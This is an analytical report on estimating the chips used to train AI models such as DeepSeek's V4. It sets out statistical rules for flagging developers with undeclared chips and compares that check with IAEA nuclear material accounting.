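DePue also estimated how many chips the training would have needed, assuming that the type of chip that created the weights also trained them. For V4-Flash, he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks at 35% utilisation, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips.

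DeepSeek published V4-Flash's active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can check this:

6 × (13×10^9) × (32×10^12) ≈ 2.5×10^24 FLOP

2.5×10^24 ÷ (2,250×10^12 × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 36,700 chip-days

The B200 and the B300 both peak at 2,250×10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, so the estimate is the same whichever one DeepSeek used. It is about 870 chips for six weeks or 660 for eight, which is about 37,000 chip-days either way. If DePue's lower chip count goes with the longer run, his estimate is 56,000 to 63,000 chip-days, 1.5 to 1.7 times as many.

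The difference could come from a higher token count or from an allowance for work the formula leaves out, such as the specialist models DeepSeek trained for V4. Number formats can't explain it, because applying 35% to the FP8 peak would give only 330 to 440 chips, even further from DePue's figure.

The formula does give something close to his figure at a lower utilisation rate. The table uses the averages of two published training runs on Blackwell chips:

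| Utilisation of BF16 peak | Source of the rate | Chip-days for V4-Flash | Chips for eight weeks | Chips for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | DePue's assumption | 36,700 | 660 | 870 |
| 22% | Covenant-72B | 58,400 | 1,040 | 1,390 |
| 18% | Beam | 71,300 | 1,270 | 1,700 |

At 22% utilisation, the range almost matches DePue's 1,000 to 1,500. Neither run is an ideal comparison, and an experienced team like DeepSeek's may have achieved higher utilisation. DePue's count is plausible, but it doesn't follow from 35% utilisation and DeepSeek's published figures.

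The iXBT article and Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* both give DePue's estimates for the larger models as about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3, with a total of about 12,000 for all five runs. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a range of 7,000 to 22,000 for the total. The Vanguard describes a version of the report revised on 12 November, the day it came out, so anyone quoting a count should check which version it comes from.

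Mahadik reports that DePue expected the V4-Pro and K3 runs to have taken two to three months each. V4-Pro's published figures give 9.7×10^24 FLOP, or about 128,000 chip-days on GB200s at 35% utilisation. Finishing in 60 to 90 days would take between 1,430 and 2,140 chips, again fewer than DePue's estimate of 3,000. At 22% utilisation, it would take between 2,270 and 3,400, a range that includes his estimate.

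At 35% utilisation over 60 to 90 days, DePue's count of 4,500 GB200s implies that K3's training used between 2.0×10^25 and 3.1×10^25 FLOP. That would be about as much as went into training Developer A's model, or somewhat less if DePue's count is again too high for his utilisation rate.

The total of 12,000 adds up the chips needed for each run, so it would overstate a developer's stock if the developer used the same chips for more than one run. DeepSeek is the only company with two of the five runs. Its two models have different Blackwell patterns, which suggests it used separate clusters, at least when it created the weights. An error in the assumed utilisation would shift all five estimates in the same direction.

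DePue estimated that the clusters for V4-Pro and K3 cost $200 million to $300 million each, at about $70,000 per chip, a price he based on the reported cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. If the developers rented the chips instead of buying them, they would have spent much less. At B300 rental prices of $4.55 to $7.19 per chip per hour, 3,000 chips for 60 to 90 days would cost between $20 million and $47 million.

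The Vanguard reports that the researchers were not confident in their chip counts, because the assumptions behind those counts can't be confirmed from the weights. The counts are much weaker evidence than the patterns, and they add little to what an outsider could already calculate from DeepSeek's technical report.

The compute estimates also don't show a shortage of declared chips. V3's 2,048 H800s, at the efficiency they reached for V3, could have trained V4-Flash in about 43 days and V4-Pro in about 168, both well within Epoch AI's 8.6-month ceiling. An analyst who compared only the quantities would have missed that DeepSeek had used another type of chip, which the pattern in the weights showed.

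The counts are more useful for checking other claims. Kasanmascheff notes a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwells. At 22% utilisation, 2,000 GB200s could have trained V4-Pro in about 102 days. The report is therefore consistent with DePue's findings, although 2,000 is a third below his estimate for V4-Pro.

### Replication and responses

As of mid-November, few people outside DePue's group had checked the work. Soha reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently verified the results, but didn't name them. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found that the public code repository covered five sets of weights and omitted V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue was offering reviewers his scripts,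 selected rows and test outputs on request.

The V4-Flash result should be the easiest to replicate. The weights are public and the test uses unmodified PyTorch, so a reviewer who has the seed and the settings needs only an hour or two on a rented B300 and an H100. If the B300 reproduces the same 445 rows and the H100 does not, there would be little doubt about which layout created them. Checking the 24 models with disclosed hardware would take longer but better test the method overall, especially for the models that DePue has not tested on a physical Blackwell.

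The Vanguard found no comment from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Ant Group in the sources it reviewed. A company that disagreed with the findings could publish the code and settings that created its starting weights, along with the job's log. If the code produced the published rows on a Hopper chip, DePue's result for that model would be wrong. Logs of the training run would show whether Blackwells also did the training, but probably only the developers, or the cloud companies that rented them the chips, have those logs.

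## Deciding when a gap is evidence of undeclared chips

The central estimate for Developer A is 11,000 H100s, which is 3,000 above its declared stock, but estimates like this are often wrong by much more. Even an unbiased estimate is too high about half the time. An analyst who treated every excess as evidence of undeclared chips would therefore suspect about half of the developers that had used exactly the chips they declared.

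### The decision rule

A better rule is to flag a developer only if the estimate exceeds the declared stock by more than its error would usually produce:

flag if ln(required chips ÷ declared chips) > 1.645 × σ

Here σ is the log error, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate. If that logarithm follows a bell curve, it is more than 1.645σ too high 5% of the time. This 5% is the false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging a developer that used only its declared chips.

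Developer A's log error is 0.745, which is another way of stating the 3.4-fold margin on its chip count. The line is therefore:

8,000 × e^(1.645 × 0.745) ≈ 8,000 × 3.4 ≈ 27,000 chips

If Developer A had used exactly the 8,000 chips it declared, an analyst would still estimate 11,000 or more about a third of the time, so an estimate of 11,000 is no evidence of undeclared chips.

The large error also makes real cheating hard to detect. If Developer A had secretly used twice its declared stock, the analyst would flag it only 24% of the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the run must have needed far more chips:

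8,000 × e^((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.745) ≈ 71,000 chips

That is about nine times the declared stock. To detect a doubling with the same confidence, the analyst would have to reduce the log error to ln 2 ÷ 2.927, or about 0.24, so that the 90% range is no wider than a factor of 1.5 either way. The table shows which information would reduce the error that much.

| What the analyst knows exactly | Log error | Line for a flag (H100s) | True requirement with a 90% chance of detection (H100s) |
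|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.745 | 27,000 | 71,000 |
| Training compute | 0.33 | 13,800 | 21,100 |
| Training compute and utilisation | 0.28 | 12,600 | 18,100 |
| Training compute and run length | 0.18 | 10,700 | 13,500 |

Only the last row is good enough to detect a doubling, so an analyst with a reliable token count should ask for the dates of the run before worrying about utilisation.

The 5% rate applies to a developer that needed every declared chip for its run. If the run needed only 4,000 of the 8,000, the rate falls to about 0.5%.

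The rate also assumes that compliant developers train for 60 to 150 days. A compliant developer with 8,000 chips might instead train for 8.6 months, Epoch AI's upper limit on run length. An analyst who assumed 60 to 150 days would typically estimate that this developer needed 22,000 chips, and would flag it 38% of the time. When a developer is short of chips, it is safer to assume the longest plausible run. On that assumption, Developer A's model would have needed only about 4,000 chips.

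### Chips that were busy with other work

So far the test has compared the estimate with all 8,000 chips. If only 40% of them (3,200) were free for the final run, the line falls to 3,200 × 3.4, or about 10,900. The estimate of 11,000 is just above that.

But the 40% is itself a guess. If the free share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, it is uncertain by a factor of two either way, which is a log error of 0.42. Combining the two errors gives:

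√(0.745² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.86

3,200 × e^(1.645 × 0.86) ≈ 13,100 chips

The estimate is now below the line, so the analyst removes the flag. They had raised it only because they treated a guess about the free share as a fact.

When an estimate is this close to the line, an analyst should report more than whether it crossed. A compliant developer would get an estimate of at least 11,000 about 4.9% of the time if the free share is fixed at 40%, and 7.5% of the time if the share is uncertain. These are nearly the same strength of evidence, but only the first produces a flag.

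### What a flag is worth

A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that a flagged developer is 95% likely to have hidden chips. That probability also depends on how common hidden chips are and how often the test detects them. Bayes' rule combines these:

odds after the estimate = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this estimate if the developer hid chips, divided by the probability of getting it if the developer didn't. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the manual for a nuclear accounting program, uses a ratio of two bell curves in the same way to show how measurement error hides a loss.

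Suppose Developer A used either its 8,000 declared chips or 16,000 in total. The estimate of 11,000 is 0.43 standard deviations above the first figure and 0.50 below the second:

likelihood ratio = e^((0.43² − 0.50²) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.97

The estimate is therefore slightly more likely if Developer A was honest. Assuming a different number of hidden chips barely strengthens the accusation, because the likelihood ratio is at most 1.1, which it reaches if the true total was exactly 11,000. A ratio of 1.1 would raise an analyst's probability of hidden chips from 10% to 11%.

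An estimate of 27,000, right at the line, would give a likelihood ratio of about 3 for the 16,000-chip hypothesis and at most 3.9 for any other. A ratio of 3 would raise the probability of undeclared chips from 10% to 25%, so the developer would still probably be innocent. With a log error of 0.24, an estimate of 16,000 would give a ratio of about 65 and raise the probability from 10% to 88%.

The starting 10% is a judgement, which might reflect a developer's record, how easily it could buy smuggled chips, or a report from a former employee. People will disagree about it, so an analyst should publish the likelihood ratio separately and let readers apply their own starting odds.

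The two-thirds chance that Developer A's run needed more than 8,000 chips is different from the chance that Developer A has undeclared chips, because it doesn't account for how rare they may be.

### Testing many developers

False alarms accumulate as analysts test more developers. If 40 compliant developers had each needed all their declared chips, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

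1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

On average, the analyst would flag two of them. If each had needed only half its stock, the chance would fall to about 18%. If the estimates shared an error, such as the same wrong assumption about utilisation, false alarms would come in clusters.

To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 40 developers at 5%, the analyst would have to set the false-alarm rate for each at about 0.13%. The threshold would then rise to 9.5 times the declared stock, or 76,000 chips for Developer A, and the analyst would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap if the training run truly required about 25 times the stock. The 9.5-fold threshold is close to the tenfold discrepancy that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance, though they were comparing two estimates supplied by the same developer. For Developer A's chip count, a tenfold threshold would have a false-alarm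 rate of about 0.1%.

Suppose 2 of the 40 developers had secretly used twice their declared chips and the other 38 had used exactly what they declared. With the 5% line, the analyst would flag an average of 0.5 cheating developers and 1.9 honest ones. Only about one flag in five would be right, so a flag should lead to more questions, not an accusation.

### The comparison with nuclear accounting

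Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For each part of a plant, it tests the "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the difference is almost never zero because every measurement has some error. Inspectors combine these errors into a standard error for the whole balance. They treat a difference as statistically significant if it is more than about two or three standard errors from zero, depending on the false-alarm rate they want.

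| | Nuclear material accounting | Comparison for Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | From 0.2% at an enrichment plant to 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a waste store | A factor of 2.1 |
| False-alarm rate | Usually small, such as 1% | 5% |
| Detection probability | 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the level of checking | 24% for a doubling, 90% for a ninefold excess |
| Amount that matters | 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | None agreed |

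The IAEA's figures in the table are expectations and planning targets. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4* gives a looser false-alarm rate of 5% a year as common for safeguards tests. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. A chip agreement could also start with provisional goals, but its parties would need to decide how many hidden chips matter before anyone could say whether a 24% chance of detection was acceptable.

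The waste store has the largest error in the IAEA's list, at 25%. That is about the same as the 0.24 error a chip comparison would need to detect a doubling. The error in Developer A's estimate is three times as large.

Even a small percentage error can hide a lot of nuclear material. If a reprocessing plant's material balance covered 800 kilograms of plutonium, a 1% error would be 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a theft would have to reach about 23 kilograms for inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The IAEA calls hiding a theft within the error "diversion into MUF", where MUF means "material unaccounted for". A developer could similarly hide its use of undeclared chips by keeping its models small enough that analysts' compute estimates stay below the threshold for flagging a gap.

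Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material left in a plant and compare it with the books, but only logs show whether and how a developer used a past chip-hour. Inspectors also calculate their errors from years of paired measurements, made by operators and by inspectors. The ranges for Developer A are analysts' judgements, so the 5% false-alarm rate is only as reliable as those ranges.

Nuclear accounting is also mainly used to find material missing from a declared plant, while a chip comparison is used to find work that the declared chips couldn't have done. The nuclear equivalent of such work is a negative balance, which the IAEA calls a gain.

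Counting the chips themselves is more like the IAEA's accounting at facilities that hold only separate, identifiable items, such as most reactors with their fuel assemblies. There, the unaccounted-for material should be exactly zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. Chips with serial numbers are also separate, identifiable items, so if a register listed 8,000 H100s for Developer A and inspectors found 8,001, they wouldn't need a statistical test before investigating.

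One finding from nuclear accounting does carry over. According to Sandia National Laboratories, research in the 1980s found that drawing up balances more often or for smaller areas doesn't improve the chance of detecting a loss spread over time, even though each balance has a smaller error. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test for a loss over three months is a single balance for the three months. Smaller balances help to locate a loss and can help detect a sudden one.

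For chips, this suggests adding up the estimated compute of a developer's models over a year instead of testing each model separately. If Developer A published four similar models in a year and their errors were independent, the threshold would fall from 3.4 times the declared stock to about 1.9 times. The analyst also wouldn't need to guess how long each run took, because the whole year's chip-days would be available.

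### When the type of chip matters more than the number

IAEA inspectors also use a method that doesn't depend on material balances. They wipe surfaces with clean cloth and analyse the particles for traces of undeclared material. If they find even one particle of highly enriched uranium at a plant declared as making only low-enriched fuel, they have reason to question the declaration, even if the plant's accounts balance.

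The Blackwell patterns in Chinese models are a similar kind of evidence. Suppose Developer A had declared 8,000 H100s and no Blackwells, and its model's starting weights had a Blackwell pattern. An analyst could not explain the discrepancy by adjusting utilisation, run length or the token count. If the run had used Blackwells throughout, it might have needed 4,000 or 10,000 of them, but Developer A declared none.

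The trace also gives a higher likelihood ratio. Tests by Will DePue on models with known hardware leave room for an error rate of up to 12%. If false Blackwell results are no more common than that, and developers that use Blackwells usually leave the pattern, a Blackwell result is at least about eight times as likely from a developer that used the chips as from one that didn't. That would raise a starting probability of 10% to about 48%, while the estimate of 11,000 chips raised it to only 11%. A bit-for-bit match on a physical chip, as with DeepSeek's V4-Flash, would raise it much further.

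This evidence raises only the probability that somebody used a Blackwell, since the trace would look the same whether Developer A secretly owned the chip, rented it abroad, or started from another company's model. The analyst can't rule out renting before seeing the leases.

The declaration also has to be complete. If Developer A had only mentioned its H100s in a technical report, a Blackwell trace would not contradict the report. If the developer had signed an inventory of every chip it owned or used, the trace would show either that the inventory was wrong or that somebody else had created the weights. The analyst would also need to rule out a look-alike chip, such as a partly disabled AMD MI300X.

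The IAEA's swipe samples have similar problems. An inspector's clothing can contaminate a sample, so inspectors take check samples from their own hands and clothes before entering a site. An analyst can similarly run the same test on models whose chips are known.

A trace of the chip type can't replace the quantity test. If Developer A hid 3,100 extra H100s, its model would have the same pattern as one trained only on its declared chips. A trace also doesn't show how many chips were used.

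### Checks before an accusation

An analyst who has flagged a gap should work through the innocent explanations, starting with those that can be settled from public files and ending with those that need other companies' cooperation. The table gives an order for Developer A.

| Check | What the answer could change | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the developer train the model from scratch? | Building on another company's model would cut the requirement from 11,000 H100s to about 1,500 | Saved copies of the model from the start of the run, or a test for shared origin |
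| 2. How much compute did the run take? | 17 trillion tokens would need about 3,700 chips, and 150 trillion about 33,000 | The configuration file for active parameters, and training logs for tokens |
| 3. Which chips and number format did it use? | If the H100s were plug-in cards, the run would need 14,400 | Invoices, serial numbers and the training settings |
| 4. When did the run start and finish? | 8,000 chips could have finished in about 131 days | Job logs and delivery notes |
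| 5. What does "8,000" count? | It might leave out a subsidiary's chips or those at another site | Asset registers and delivery records for the whole group |
| 6. What else were the chips doing? | The number free might be 3,200 or all 8,000 | Job logs and records of user traffic |
| 7. Did the developer use anyone else's chips? | 3,100 rented H100s would close the gap on a 90-day run | Leases, confirmed by the cloud company's usage logs |
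| 8. Does it have other chips? | Any gap that remains | A physical inventory checked against the makers' sales records |

The analyst should recalculate the line after every answer, because each one narrows the error and can move the estimate. If Developer A documented 50 trillion tokens and a 95-day run, the estimate would stay at 11,000 but the line would fall to 10,700. The estimate would then be above the line and raise a flag, so the analyst would ask whether Developer A could document utilisation of about 46%, the rate 8,000 chips would have needed. An answer can also end the inquiry early. If Developer A proved that it had started from another company's model, the analyst would have no reason to ask for its leases.

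A developer with an innocent explanation has a reason to volunteer these records. Voluntary disclosure may be the only practical way for European regulators to get some of them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU law is hard to enforce. They suggest encouraging developers to request usage data from their cloud companies as proof of compliance, without legally requiring the cloud companies to provide it.

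Under an international agreement, inspectors could demand more. Baker and colleagues describe what they could do when findings are ambiguous, in increasing order of severity:

1. Ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in some arms-control agreements.
2. Investigate particular sites, staff or activities more closely. When the IAEA has doubts about a nuclear facility, it can have the whole inventory checked again, which is slow and costly.
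3. Use more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code.
4. In extreme cases, demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a developer can't commit a serious violation through many ambiguous small ones.

For a gap like Developer A's, clarification would be enough for now. Anything from the fourth step on would need much stronger evidence than a statistical flag, because switching off 8,000 chips would be very expensive for a company that is probably innocent.

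When inspectors look for unexplained chip-hours at a declared data centre, Baker and colleagues advise assuming high utilisation, so that a developer can't hide a secret run by being more efficient than expected. But this assumption can make an honest developer look guilty. If Developer A's run took 1.0 million chip-days at 35% utilisation and inspectors assumed 50%, they could account for only about 700,000. The other 300,000 would look like enough for a secret run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

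In the comparison with a published model, assuming high utilisation has the opposite effect. It lowers the estimated number of chips, which protects an honest developer but makes hidden chips harder to detect. An analyst who uses a "conservative" utilisation rate from one kind of check in the other could make the error they meant to avoid more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest using a rate achievable in practice and helping inefficient developers to reach it.

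### Is the check too coarse?

A critic could argue that comparing total compute with total chips is too imprecise to be worth doing, because a test that misses a doubling three times out of four would rarely catch a careful cheat. It would also miss almost every smaller violation, including the 3,100-chip shortfall that Developer A appears to have on a 90-day run.

The problem may also get worse. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that needs 27,000 chips to reach a given level of ability today would need about 9,000 chips one year later, and could spread them over several sites. Smaller hidden facilities would also be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's frontier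 AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on one check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations separately: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A hidden cluster needs builders, maintenance workers, suppliers and accountants, any of whom might report it even if the published model showed no sign of it.

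As an illustration, suppose that the quantity test has a 24% chance of catching a doubling, and that a whistleblower programme and intelligence agencies each have a 30% chance. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it is:

1 − (0.76 × 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 63%

But false alarms also add up. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest developer would face a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. This is a good reason to use the quantity test for screening, only to decide whom to question next. An analyst could then accept a false-alarm rate of 30%. For Developer A, the threshold would fall to about 11,800 chips, and the test would catch a doubling about two thirds of the time. This makes sense only if follow-up questions take little effort and nobody treats them as an accusation.

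The reply is weaker in practice because most of the other layers don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round the chip features and external devices until there is much more research, although whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. For now, outsiders have only leaks, export records, intelligence that governments choose to publish, and traces in the weights. Even with this evidence, a quantity test can't support an accusation over a gap the size of Developer A's.

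A much larger gap can be evidence of undeclared chips. If Developer A had declared only 1,000 chips, the threshold would be about 3,400, and error alone would produce an estimate of 11,000 less than once in a thousand times. The analyst would still have to rule out a borrowed base model and rented chips, but could no longer attribute the gap to a poor guess at utilisation.
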